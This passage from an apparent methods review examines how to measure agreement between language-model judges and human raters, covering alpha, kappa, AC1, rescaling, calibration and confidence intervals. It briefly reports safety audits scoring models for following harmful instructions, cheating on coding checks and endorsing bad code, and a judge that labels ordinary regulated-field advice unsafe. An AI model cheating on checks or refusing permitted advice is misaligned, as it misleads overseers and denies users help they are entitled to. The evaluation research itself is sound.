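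On fluency, ordinal alpha between the models and the experts was −0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen. A difference in level can make alpha negative by itself, as it did for the two invented models that used 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. Gemma and Qwen ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did. Kendall's tau between the unrounded scores and the experts' ratings was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.44 on the other three qualities. The negative alphas therefore came mainly from a difference in level, and partly from rather weak agreement on order.

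The fluency prompt included an instruction to look for capitalisation errors, and every summary in this dataset is in lower case. A model that followed the prompt literally would take points off nearly all of them. A general tendency to avoid 5s fits the results less well, because Gemma gave 5 more often than any other score for relevance, where the experts most often gave 4. Low fluency scores are also not unique to language models. The median rating from five crowd workers had an alpha of −0.39 with the experts on fluency, and the crowd's most common score was 4 on all four qualities.

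Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency ratings from each model's internal activations just before it gave a score. Alpha between the predictions and the experts' ratings was between 0.42 and 0.60, about as high as between one expert and the median of the other two (0.57 on average). The classifiers had an advantage over the scorers because they had learned from the experts' ratings. But classifiers trained in the same way on each model's output scores did less well than those trained on activations, so the activations contained some information about fluency that the scores did not.

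### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

The strongest evidence that models avoid both ends of a scale comes from a medical test. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score 597 drawings. People had scored 97 of these drawings 0 and about 100 at each of the other scores.

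GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, slightly more often than a vision model trained on such drawings (91%). It did much worse at the ends of the scale:

- Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, GPT-5 scored 34 as 0 and 57 as 1.
- Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, GPT-5 scored 22 as 5 and 60 as 4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those last 100 drawings.

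GPT-5's errors at the two ends of the scale seem to differ in kind. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to only 2 of the drawings that people had scored 1, so its 0s were nearly always right. It gave too few of them, which is a failure of level. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 that people had scored 5. This may be a failure of order, in which GPT-5 could not distinguish the drawings people scored 4 from those they scored 5. That explanation fits the counts at least as well as Zhang and colleagues' reading, which is that GPT-5 can give a 5 but tends not to, because a model that merely gave too few 5s would still give them to the best drawings.

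Scored examples in the prompt helped, mostly with the 5s. With 30 examples, five for each score, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the 5s instead of 22%, and 41% of the 0s instead of 35%. To test whether GPT-5 avoided extreme scores because it was cautious about medical judgments, Zhang and colleagues removed the medical vocabulary from the prompt. GPT-5 then recognised only 5% of the 5s, so caution of that kind is an unlikely cause. They suggest that training on human preferences passes on people's dislike of extreme ratings. None of their experiments tests this, but comparing a model's scores before and after such training would.

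The study's screening rule treats a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, so giving a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, doesn't change the result. But the same errors would matter to a clinic tracking patients' decline from year to year.

### Regression to the mean

Sorting outputs by one scorer's ratings can make another scorer's ratings look compressed through noise alone, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose two equally good markers have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.7. If the first marker places a group of essays two standard deviations above the mean, the second marker's scores for those essays will average only 1.4 standard deviations above it. Bland and Altman's plot avoids this problem by using the average of both scores.

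The ends of the scale add to the problem, because errors there can go in only one direction. A scorer can overrate a drawing that deserves a 0 but can't underrate it.

Both effects could have inflated the compression in the clock study, which sorts the drawings by the human score. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 test drawings had a score of 0. If people had wrongly given a 0 to 0.2% of the drawings that deserved a higher score, about 25 of the 97 would be errors. The trained vision model offers a partial check because Zhang and colleagues measured it against the same human scores. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and its slope was only about 0.05 steeper than GPT-5's. GPT-5 compressed its scores more than the trained model, but by much less than its results on the 0s and 5s suggest.

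Sunkavalli's check with two trained markers is more direct because he sorted the English essays by the first marker's marks and compared the models with the second's, so the two sets of marks did not share the same errors. For each model, he calculated how its gap from the second marker's marks changed between the weakest and the strongest essays.

All eleven models showed compression on the two sets where it remained. The median change was −0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 (14% of the range) and −3.28 points on a scale with a range of 12 (27%). The pattern reversed on the set of long narrative essays. The median change there was +2.04 points on a range of 25, so the typical model separated strong essays from weak ones more than the second person did. Sunkavalli therefore treats the compression in his Portuguese data as an upper limit.

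This test removes the effect of the first person's errors, but it can't show why a model's marks rise too slowly. The model may use a narrow part of the scale, or it may use the whole scale but reward different qualities than people do. Comparing the spreads of the marks would help tell these apart.

An evaluator comparing a smaller model with a larger one can use the method by sorting the outputs by a third scorer's ratings. A second run of the larger model would be a poor substitute for the third scorer, because a model that overrates an output in one run will often overrate it again in the next.

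### No study isolates model size

None of these studies shows whether smaller models avoid extreme scores more than larger ones do. The clock study used commercial models from three developers, and the two models that rated summaries are about the same size. Jordan and colleagues ran models with 8, 12, 27 and 70 billion parameters but compared the distribution of scores with people's only for the 12-billion model.

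Li and colleagues come closest, because they tested two sizes of the same model family, Qwen3. On one benchmark, listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 46% of the 8-billion-parameter model's ratings and 29% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model was more sensitive to this change in the prompt, but a scorer can be sensitive to the prompt whether it uses a wide or a narrow part of the scale. In the ten-output example, the smaller model's scores are compressed only because the ratings were invented that way.

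## Does normalising the ratings remove the disagreement?

When a smaller model only uses the scores from 4 to 7, evaluators often normalise its ratings, for example by stretching them to cover the whole scale. The effect on alpha depends on whether both models' ratings go through the same formula. The table shows the ten-output example under several rescalings.

| Rescaling | r | rho | Interval alpha | Ordinal alpha |
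|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.629 | 0.784 |
| Common, 1–10 onto 0–1 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.629 | 0.784 |
| Separate, by mean and standard deviation | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.939 |
| Separate, by minimum and maximum | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.960 |
| Separate, ratings replaced by ranks | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.939 |
| Smaller model matched to the larger's quantiles | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.948 |

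The common rescaling divides every distance between two ratings by 9. This divides the squared distances in both the observed and the expected disagreement by 81, so the factor cancels and interval alpha stays the same. The pooled order of the ratings doesn't change either, so ordinal alpha also stays the same.

Rescaling each model's ratings separately raises interval alpha from 0.629 to about 0.98, even though the original ratings are the same. With minimum–maximum rescaling, a 7 from the smaller model and a 10 from the larger both become 1.0, so alpha treats them as perfect agreement.

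### Why alpha turns into r

To standardise a scorer's ratings, the evaluator subtracts that scorer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both scorers then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For N outputs, the squared ratings of each scorer add up to N, and the products of the paired ratings add up to rN. The observed disagreement is therefore

Dₒ = (N + N − 2rN) / N = 2(1 − r)

The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all pairs of the 2N pooled ratings. That equals twice their variance, calculated with 2N − 1 in the denominator:

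Dₑ = 2 × 2N / (2N − 1) = 4N / (2N − 1)

Putting both into α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ gives

α = 1 − (1 − r)(2N − 1) / (2N) = r + (1 − r) / (2N)

For the ten outputs, interval alpha is 0.977 + 0.023/20 = 0.978. With 100 outputs and a positive r, interval alpha is within 0.005 of Pearson's r. Lin's coefficient becomes exactly r, because its correction factor is 1 when the means and spreads are equal.

After each model's scores are standardised separately, alpha no longer measures absolute agreement. The version of the smaller model that scored every output three points higher had an interval alpha of 0.242, and standardising also raises that to 0.978. A reader who sees only the standardised figure can't tell the two versions apart. Krippendorff's thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800 also no longer mean what he intended, because the evaluator is in effect applying them to a correlation.

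A paper that reports alpha on "normalised" ratings needs to state how it rescaled them. Mapping the 1–10 scale onto 0–1 for every judge leaves interval alpha unchanged, but normalising each judge's scores separately changes what alpha measures. If the method isn't stated, an interval alpha almost equal to Pearson's r is a reason to ask, because the two models may be equally strict or separate normalisation may have removed a difference in strictness.

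Standardising each scorer's ratings separately is appropriate when combining scorers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on human raters of translations, explains that without this step harsh raters would dominate a ranking based on averages, because their scores are larger in magnitude. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) standardises each scorer in a panel of twelve language models to check whether its results depend on differences in severity. The mean r between pairs of those models was 0.609. An interval alpha computed on their standardised scores would also be close to 0.61, however much the models differed in severity.

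### One outlying score

Minimum–maximum rescaling depends on just two ratings per scorer, so one unusual rating can change the rescaled values of the others. Suppose the smaller model had given the first output a 1 instead of a 4. The larger model also gave it a 1, so agreement improves, and interval alpha on the raw ratings rises from 0.629 to 0.729. But the smaller model's range is now 1 to 7, so its remaining 4s become 0.5 instead of 0 and its 5s become 0.67 instead of 0.33. As a result, alpha after separate minimum–maximum rescaling falls from 0.977 to 0.723.

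Standardising is less fragile, but in the same example its alpha still falls from 0.978 to 0.888. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, suggest the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) as a more robust pair. But if a model scorer gives the same score more than half the time, the interquartile range can be zero.

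Bunched scores are also a problem for standardising, which magnifies small differences between them whether or not those differences mean anything. One human rater in Knowles and Lo's data scored 100 translated segments on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only the scores from 83 to 87, and gave 51 segments an 85. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.8, so a one-point difference becomes about 1.3 standard deviations. For a rater whose scores had a standard deviation of 20, 1.3 standard deviations would be 26 points.

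### Matching ranks and quantiles

Standardising shifts and rescales a set of ratings but keeps the shape of their distribution. If one scorer gives mostly high scores with a few low ones, and another puts most of its scores at the two ends of the scale, their distributions will still have different shapes afterwards. Replacing ratings with ranks removes most of that difference, but a rank is no longer a score. It gives an output's position among the outputs rated with it, so the best output gets the top rank even if all of them are bad.

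*Quantile matching* keeps the original scale. For each score the smaller model gives, the evaluator finds the share of that model's ratings at or below it, then looks up the score at which the larger model reaches the same share. In the ten-output example, 30% of the smaller model's ratings are 4 or lower, and 30% of the larger model's are 2 or lower, so a 4 becomes a 2. The same method leaves a 5 unchanged, and turns a 6 into an 8 and a 7 into a 10. The smaller model's converted scores are now extreme for all six outputs that the larger model scored 1, 2, 9 or 10.

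The smaller model's rescaled scores still differ from the larger model's. The outputs that the larger model scored 1 and the one it scored 2 all get a 2, because the smaller model tied them and no rescaling can separate ties. The smaller model's average also rises from 5.5 to 6.2, because the rescaling fits its four distinct scores to a distribution with eight.

*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) applies a percentile method of this kind to human ratings. Five people watched video of drivers in a partly self-driving car and rated, from 1 to 5, how ready each driver was to take control. On 20 clips that all five had rated, normalising raised the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement from 0.415 to 0.582. The consistency version, which ignores differences in severity, was 0.584 before and 0.580 after. Normalising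 raised absolute agreement only to the level of consistency, as expected, because the remaining disagreement was about the drivers.

### Rescaling the sample or learning a rule

For every figure in the first table, the evaluator used the same ten outputs to choose the rescaling and to measure the agreement. Standardising the test sample makes the means and spreads equal by construction, so it can't show that they would be equal on the next batch.

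Normalising can even damage the smaller model's scores. If the next batch contained only good answers and the smaller model rated them all 6 or 7, minimum–maximum rescaling would turn each 6 into 0, whereas a 6 in the first batch became 0.67. Knowles and Lo found this kind of problem in translation evaluations that standardised each batch of a rater's work separately. Two segments with the same raw score could get different standardised scores, and in the worst case rho between one rater's raw and standardised scores was only 0.76. Rescaling is guaranteed to leave rho unchanged only if one formula covers all of a scorer's ratings.

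Their remedy is a shared set of segments that every rater scores. Each rater's mean and standard deviation come from that set alone, so a low mean indicates a strict rater and not a batch of poor translations. The same method works for models and is usually called *calibration*. The evaluator has the smaller model score an *anchor set*, a small set of outputs with trusted scores, learns a conversion rule from it, freezes the rule and checks it on other outputs. Deo and Trivedi did this when they learned their percentile tables on the 20 shared clips and applied them to 240 others, where absolute agreement rose from 0.517 to 0.627.

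*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared several normalisation rules on models that rated how successful a conversation between two strangers had been. It measured how far the models' scores would have to move, on average, to reproduce the distribution of human scores. On conversations outside the anchor set, the raw distance was about 0.70. With 32 randomly chosen anchors, matching the mean and spread reduced it to 0.51, but matching the minimum and maximum increased it to 1.11. With 128 anchors, matching the minimum and maximum still gave a distance of 0.96.

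The same paper shows that models' scores can share a scale and still be poor measurements. Züfle and colleagues applied their rules unchanged to 200 calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Matching the mean and spread cut the average distance between the models' distributions of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But a rule that always preferred the shorter call picked the agent that had handled the task better 65% of the time, and most of the models were no more accurate. Human raters agreed with one another on 84% of the pairs.

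### What calibration did to essay marks

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Portuguese essays that twelve models had marked on a 1,000-point scale. He drew 100 essays as anchors, used them to learn a conversion from each model's marks to the human marks, and measured the error on 400 other essays. He repeated this over 200 random splits. The table gives the models' average root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily. The last two columns cover Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models, and use a pass mark of 600 points.

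| Calibration | Error in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190.7 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160.4 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154.2 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile (quantile matching) | 177.5 | 14% | 14% |

Subtracting the average offset produced most of the improvement and needed few anchor essays. The error fell to 167 points with ten essays and to 162 with thirty. The further gain from the linear method is too small to distinguish from chance.

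With the offset, Nova Lite gave the wrong result for 26% of the essays, down from 57%. The offset also moved many of the errors to the other side of the pass mark, and the kind of error that remains may matter a great deal to a student.

The equipercentile method's poor result has a simpler explanation than overfitting, which Sunkavalli blames. The method gives the models' scores the same spread as the human marks, and this produces a larger error than fitting a line by least squares. The human marks have a standard deviation s of about 180 points, and the models' average correlation r with them is about 0.515. A calibrated scorer with the same mean and spread as the human marks has an error of s√(2(1 − r)), or 177 points. If the evaluator instead fits the line that minimises the squared error, the error is s√(1 − r²), or 154 points. These are almost exactly the two figures in the table.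 At this correlation, a scorer with the same spread as the human marks is hardly more accurate than giving every essay the average human mark, which would produce an error of about 180 points.

The line with the smallest error shrinks the spread of the calibrated marks to r times the human spread, here from 180 points to about 93, which brings back the shortage of extreme scores. An evaluator with a weakly correlated scorer must therefore choose between the smallest error on each essay and a realistic share of very high and very low marks. When the correlation is high, this trade-off nearly disappears. In the ten-output example, the line with the smallest error turns the smaller model's 4, 5, 6 and 7 into 1.3, 4.1, 6.9 and 9.7.

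Quantile matching did much better in *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), where it ranked first of 17 methods. The study calibrated language models against human ratings from 1 to 5 on five datasets and tested them on the held-out 30% of the data. After quantile matching, the median absolute error was 0.53 points, 31% lower than for the raw scores. The verdict differs partly because the study's ranking also rewards a method for reproducing the distribution of human scores, which quantile matching is designed to do. The median rho with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

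Their results also help in judging whether a smaller model can replace a larger one. Averaged over the methods, calibration closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 points. It closed only 43% of the gap for Llama 3.2 1B, and for Qwen3.5-2B the gap grew from 0.082 to 0.197, possibly because up to a fifth of that model's answers caused processing errors. The gaps compare each model's error against human ratings, so two models with equal error can still disagree with each other about many outputs.

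### How flexible a rule, and how long it lasts

A straight line can't correct a curved relation, however many anchors the evaluator collects. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) simulated a scorer with a built-in curve and calibrated it to GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5. With 100 anchors, a straight line and a flexible neural network had about the same error per item, and both removed nearly all of the average offset. With 1,500 anchors, the network had a mean absolute error of 0.320, compared with 0.359 for the line. Because the curve was built into the simulation, the experiment doesn't show how often real scorers need the flexible method. A straight line is the sensible default for a validation sample of ordinary size.

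Calibration also has to be redone when the model or the rubric changes. When Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, each on 100 anchors, the false drop of 133 points between versions disappeared on average, and 95% of the trials came within 13 points of the correct result. An offset learned for the old version would have left the drop in place. Changing the rubric can disrupt calibration as much as changing the model. When the models gave the same essays a single overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the model.

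### Can scores from different scales be merged?

Evaluators sometimes want to combine ratings from a study that used a 0 to 5 scale with ratings from one that used a 0 to 100 scale. Dividing the first set by 5 and the second by 100 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining them this way assumes that a scorer who gives an output 4 out of 5 would have given it 80 out of 100.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether normalised scores agree across rating scales. Six models rated the same items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The study then mapped every score onto 0–1 and used the intraclass correlation to measure each model's absolute agreement with itself across the scales. The average was 0.949 for toxicity, so converting those scores is fairly safe. It was 0.740 for MT-Bench, where the models judged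 the quality of open-ended answers. Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six, had 0.972 on toxicity and 0.479 on MT-Bench. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at a setting that lets their answers vary.

Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on each scale. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The study recommends 0–5 on this basis, but 0.853 and 0.840 are so close that their order may well be due to chance. The best scale also varied by benchmark. On MT-Bench it was 0–10, at 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5.

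Dividing by the top of the scale therefore works reasonably well for merging toxicity ratings but poorly for ratings of general quality. To merge quality ratings, the evaluator can have the scorer rate the same outputs on both scales, learn the conversion from those pairs of ratings, and test it on other outputs.

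## Does a low alpha always mean that the models disagree?

Two scorers can give the same verdict on 94 of 100 outputs and still have an alpha below zero. Suppose each scorer flags three of the 100 as harmful, but never the same one. They disagree on six outputs, so the observed disagreement is 0.0600. The 200 verdicts include only six flags, so two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 0.0585. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0600 / 0.0585 = −0.03.

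If the scorers again disagree on six outputs but each flags half of the 100, two random verdicts differ about 50% of the time and alpha is 0.88. Agreement is 94% in both cases. When one of the scores is rarer, chance would produce less disagreement, so each actual disagreement lowers alpha more.

In the extreme case, one side gives every item the same answer, and Cohen's kappa is then zero however often the other side matches it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this problem in RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The standard software always puts the better response first, so the right answer is always "A" and every model gets a kappa of 0. When they shuffled the order within pairs, the 21 models they tested had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90 against the right answers.

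### The dispute over chance correction

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is the case above, in which agreement is high but the coefficient is low. The other is that kappa can be higher when the scorers differ in severity. Suppose two scorers both flag 45 of 100 outputs, both pass 15, and disagree on 40. If each scorer flags 20 of those 40, kappa is 0.12. If one scorer is stricter and flags all 40, kappa rises to 0.25. Alpha is 0.13 in both cases because it pools the two scorers' verdicts.

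Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and it estimates the share of hard items from how evenly the raters use the scores. When 3% of verdicts are flags, AC1 estimates that raters guess on 11.6% of outputs and match by luck on half of those, so chance agreement is 5.8%, compared with 94.2% under kappa. For the two scorers that never flag the same output, AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.94.

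AC1 is now common in studies with skewed labels. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses it as the main measure of agreement between a model and people. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), both on legal texts, prefer AC2, the version for ordered scores. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports AC1 for two human annotators, but not kappa. On one set of 200 pairs, the annotators agreed 92% of the time and AC1 was 0.918. But 183 of their 184 agreements were on the same label, "equivalent". If there was only one other label, kappa would be about 0.1.

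Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013) criticized chance correction more broadly. They argued that coefficients such as kappa and alpha assume raters score at random as much as they can, filling a quota for each score, whereas honest raters guess only when an item is difficult. Krippendorff replied that agreement and reliability are different. Raters can demonstrate that they tell items apart only if the items differ. If nearly every item gets the same score, there is almost no evidence that the raters would notice an item that differed.

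Zhao, Liu and Deng are right that real raters don't score at random, and no language model fills quotas. But we can interpret alpha without assuming that they do. It compares the scorers with two hypothetical ones that flag equally often but haven't looked at the outputs. This is a sensible baseline for an evaluator who wants to find rare harmful replies. In the table, each scorer flags three of 100 outputs, and only the overlap changes.

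| Outputs that both scorers flag | Agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 of 3 | 96% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 2 of 3 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Alpha is close to the share of flags that the scorers have in common. AC1 is 0.94 even when they have none in common, so it is nearly useless for measuring this overlap. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Konstantinidis and colleagues found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa does. This stability is a doubtful advantage if AC1 hardly responds to the overlap. The same paper cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what the evaluator is estimating.

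Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same data and both be correct. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Both values imply that two annotators agreed about 88% of the time. When one said no, another agreed in about 93% of cases, but when one said yes, another agreed in only about 48%. An evaluator who cares about the rare yes answers needs the 48% figure, and kappa is much closer to it than AC1 is.

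Krippendorff's argument also implies that data without variation can't show whether scorers are reliable, so a low alpha on such data doesn't prove that they are unreliable. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute, although raters agreed on all 14 items. If every score was the same, the kappa formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 was assigned by convention rather than measured.

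### Six models judge the safety of advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) contains many such cases. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B, answered yes-or-no questions about replies written by GPT-4o Mini. Of the prompts, 300 asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 were about subjects such as violence and crime. The table shows the six models' agreement on the English replies, with alpha in brackets.

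| Question | Advice prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% (0.54) | 77% (0.52) |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |
| Is it safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |

The models agreed more often about refusals on the advice prompts, yet alpha was far lower there because GPT-4o Mini almost never refused to give advice. The agreement rate and alpha together imply that only three or four of about 1,800 verdicts were "refused", so alpha depends on a handful of answers. When the models judged translations of the same replies into five other languages, agreement stayed above 99% while alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.60. All of these alphas are weak evidence of how well the models agree.

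By contrast, the alpha of −0.04 for safety reflects a real dispute about what "safe" means. By the same calculation, about 15% of the verdicts were "unsafe", which is not especially rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, and the other models mostly disagreed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the general pattern of high agreement with low alpha to one label dominating, but for this question the difference between Haiku and the other models matters more.

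They also checked whether each model gave the same verdict on a reply and its translations. GPT-4o Mini, which was judging its own replies, gave all of the advice the same safety verdict, so agreement was 100% and alpha could not be calculated. This agreement is not evidence that the model can recognise unsafe advice.

### An exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 models with human preferences on MT-Bench, where the possible verdicts are response A, response B or a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and an exact match of 0.849. They call the gap between the two figures "kappa deflation" and present it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a model's ability.

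The exact match of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511 don't appear to cover the same items. Exact match excludes every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa seems to include them, since the paper describes a three-way choice with a chance level of about one third. At that chance level, an exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, while a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement of only about 67%. So about half of the 34-point gap comes from including the ties, and the rest from correcting for chance.

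RewardBench supports this reading because it has only two possible answers and no human ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match there was 0.956. With chance agreement at one half, that gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. Much of the low kappa on MT-Bench therefore probably reflects real disagreement about when two responses are equally good. Chance agreement is lowest when all the labels are equally common, contrary to Norman and colleagues' claim that balanced labels raise it.

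### When all the scores are close together

On a longer scale, scores that are all close together lower alpha, as rare flags do, and they also lower correlations. Suppose two scorers each give an output's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, Pearson's r is 4 / (4 + 0.49) = 0.89. If the sample contains only outputs of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, r is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34, even though the scorers' errors are the same size. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

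A difference in severity also lowers alpha more when the range of ratings is narrow. If r is 0.8 and one scorer is a point more lenient, alpha is 0.75 when both scorers' ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and 0.44 when the standard deviation is 1 point.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, attribute a very low alpha to range restriction. In their safety audits, one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Three large models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) then use the transcript to rate, from 1 to 10, both how badly the tested model behaved and how realistic the scenario was. All the alphas are ordinal.

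| Behaviour tested | Alpha, behaviour | Alpha, realism | Pairwise rho, realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following harmful instructions | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Cheating on coding checks | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| Endorsing bad code under pressure | 0.75 | −0.04 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

Slater and colleagues say that the low alphas for realism seem to come from the narrow band of scores rather than from poor agreement. The data fit the part of that claim about the narrow band. Average realism varied most between groups of audits in the cheating experiment, from about 6.3 to 8.6, and there GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reached a rho of 0.68. In the experiment on bad code, the group averages lay between 8.1 and 8.8, and no pair of scorers had a rho above 0.24.

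The second half doesn't follow. A narrow band would hide poor agreement as well as good, and eight of the nine rhos are 0.31 or lower. All three models may rate most scenarios about 8 and differ at random from there. One could check this by having them also rate some deliberately unrealistic scenarios.

*Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) compares three sizes of Claude model, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each scored only seven solutions to a trivial programming task, printing "Hello, World!", on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus's scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, Sonnet's from 0.90 to 1.00 and Haiku's from 0.93 to 1.00. Interval alpha was −0.117. Pearson's r was 0.71 between Opus and Sonnet, −0.06 between Opus and Haiku, and −0.35 between Sonnet and Haiku.

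Haiku may still be able to replace Opus despite the low alpha. The average difference between any two of the models was at most 0.045, and all three passed every solution by a wide margin. With differences of that size, alpha would be about 0.98 if the outputs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25. Nobody knows whether the differences would stay that small on harder tasks. With seven outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the r of 0.71 runs from −0.10 to 0.95, and Villmow warns that the sample is too small for reliable correlations.

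However, the paper says that averaging the three models' scores gives stable results despite the low agreement, and that this supports using three scorers. The data can't show that, because the best and worst setups differ by 0.04 in average score, about as much as the scorers differ from one another.

### Sampling by score band

An evaluator can avoid a narrow range by choosing outputs from every part of the scale. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, did this for a translation benchmark. Three small models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) score from 1 to 5 how well an English sentence keeps its meaning after translation into another language and back. Most scores are near the top, so the study drew 300 translations in equal numbers from four score bands for a comparison with three professional linguists. The average model score and the average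 human score correlated at r = 0.78.

Burkert and colleagues note that the restricted range within a single band lowers correlations even when the scorers agree closely. Spreading the sample evenly over the bands raises r and alpha, as does adding extreme outputs.

They call the balanced sample a more stringent test than ordinary scoring, but whether it is depends on the statistic. Two of the models scored within one point of each other on 92% of the balanced sample and 95% of the full benchmark, so by that measure the balanced sample was harder. Yet alpha among the three models was higher on the balanced sample (0.82) than on the full benchmark (0.77). The full-benchmark figures seem to be averages over separate languages, which may account for part of the difference. Anyone who reports alpha should therefore also report how they chose the outputs and how spread out the scores were.

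### Confidence intervals for alpha

The *bootstrap* is the usual way to estimate how much an alpha depends on chance. The evaluator draws 100 outputs at random from a validation sample of 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each output keeps its pair of ratings. The evaluator then recalculates alpha, including the expected disagreement, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

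Rare scores make this interval very wide. For the two scorers that each flag half of the outputs and disagree on six, it runs from about 0.78 to 0.96. For two scorers that each flag three outputs and share two flags, alpha is 0.66, but the interval runs from about 0 to 1 because some resamples contain none of the shared flags and others contain none of the disagreements. With 1,000 outputs and the same proportions, the interval would still run from about 0.5 to 0.8.

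The bootstrap interval can also be too narrow. When the scorers share no flags, no resample can contain a shared flag, so the interval runs only from −0.05 to 0. Three flags from each scorer are too few to show that they never flag the same outputs. For proportions close to 0% or 100%, Zhao and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which doesn't have this fault. For the share of one scorer's flags that the other scorer also gives, here 0 of 3, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%.

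Resampling single outputs assumes that they are independent, and they often aren't. If ten systems answer the same ten prompts and all the harmful replies come from one prompt, those replies are not separate pieces of evidence. The evaluator should then resample whole prompts, each with all its outputs. About 35% of these resamples would leave out the dangerous prompt, so the interval would show how much the estimate depends on it. To estimate how well the scorers would agree on new systems, the evaluator should resample whole systems instead.

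Burkert and colleagues did the equivalent for correlations between results on their benchmark. They tested 53 models in 82 configurations and resampled models rather than individual configurations, because two configurations of one model are not independent. Resampling by group doesn't always widen an interval. For a correlation of 0.86 across 29 languages, resampling single languages gave an interval of 0.73 to 0.94, and resampling language families gave a narrower one of 0.77 to 0.92.

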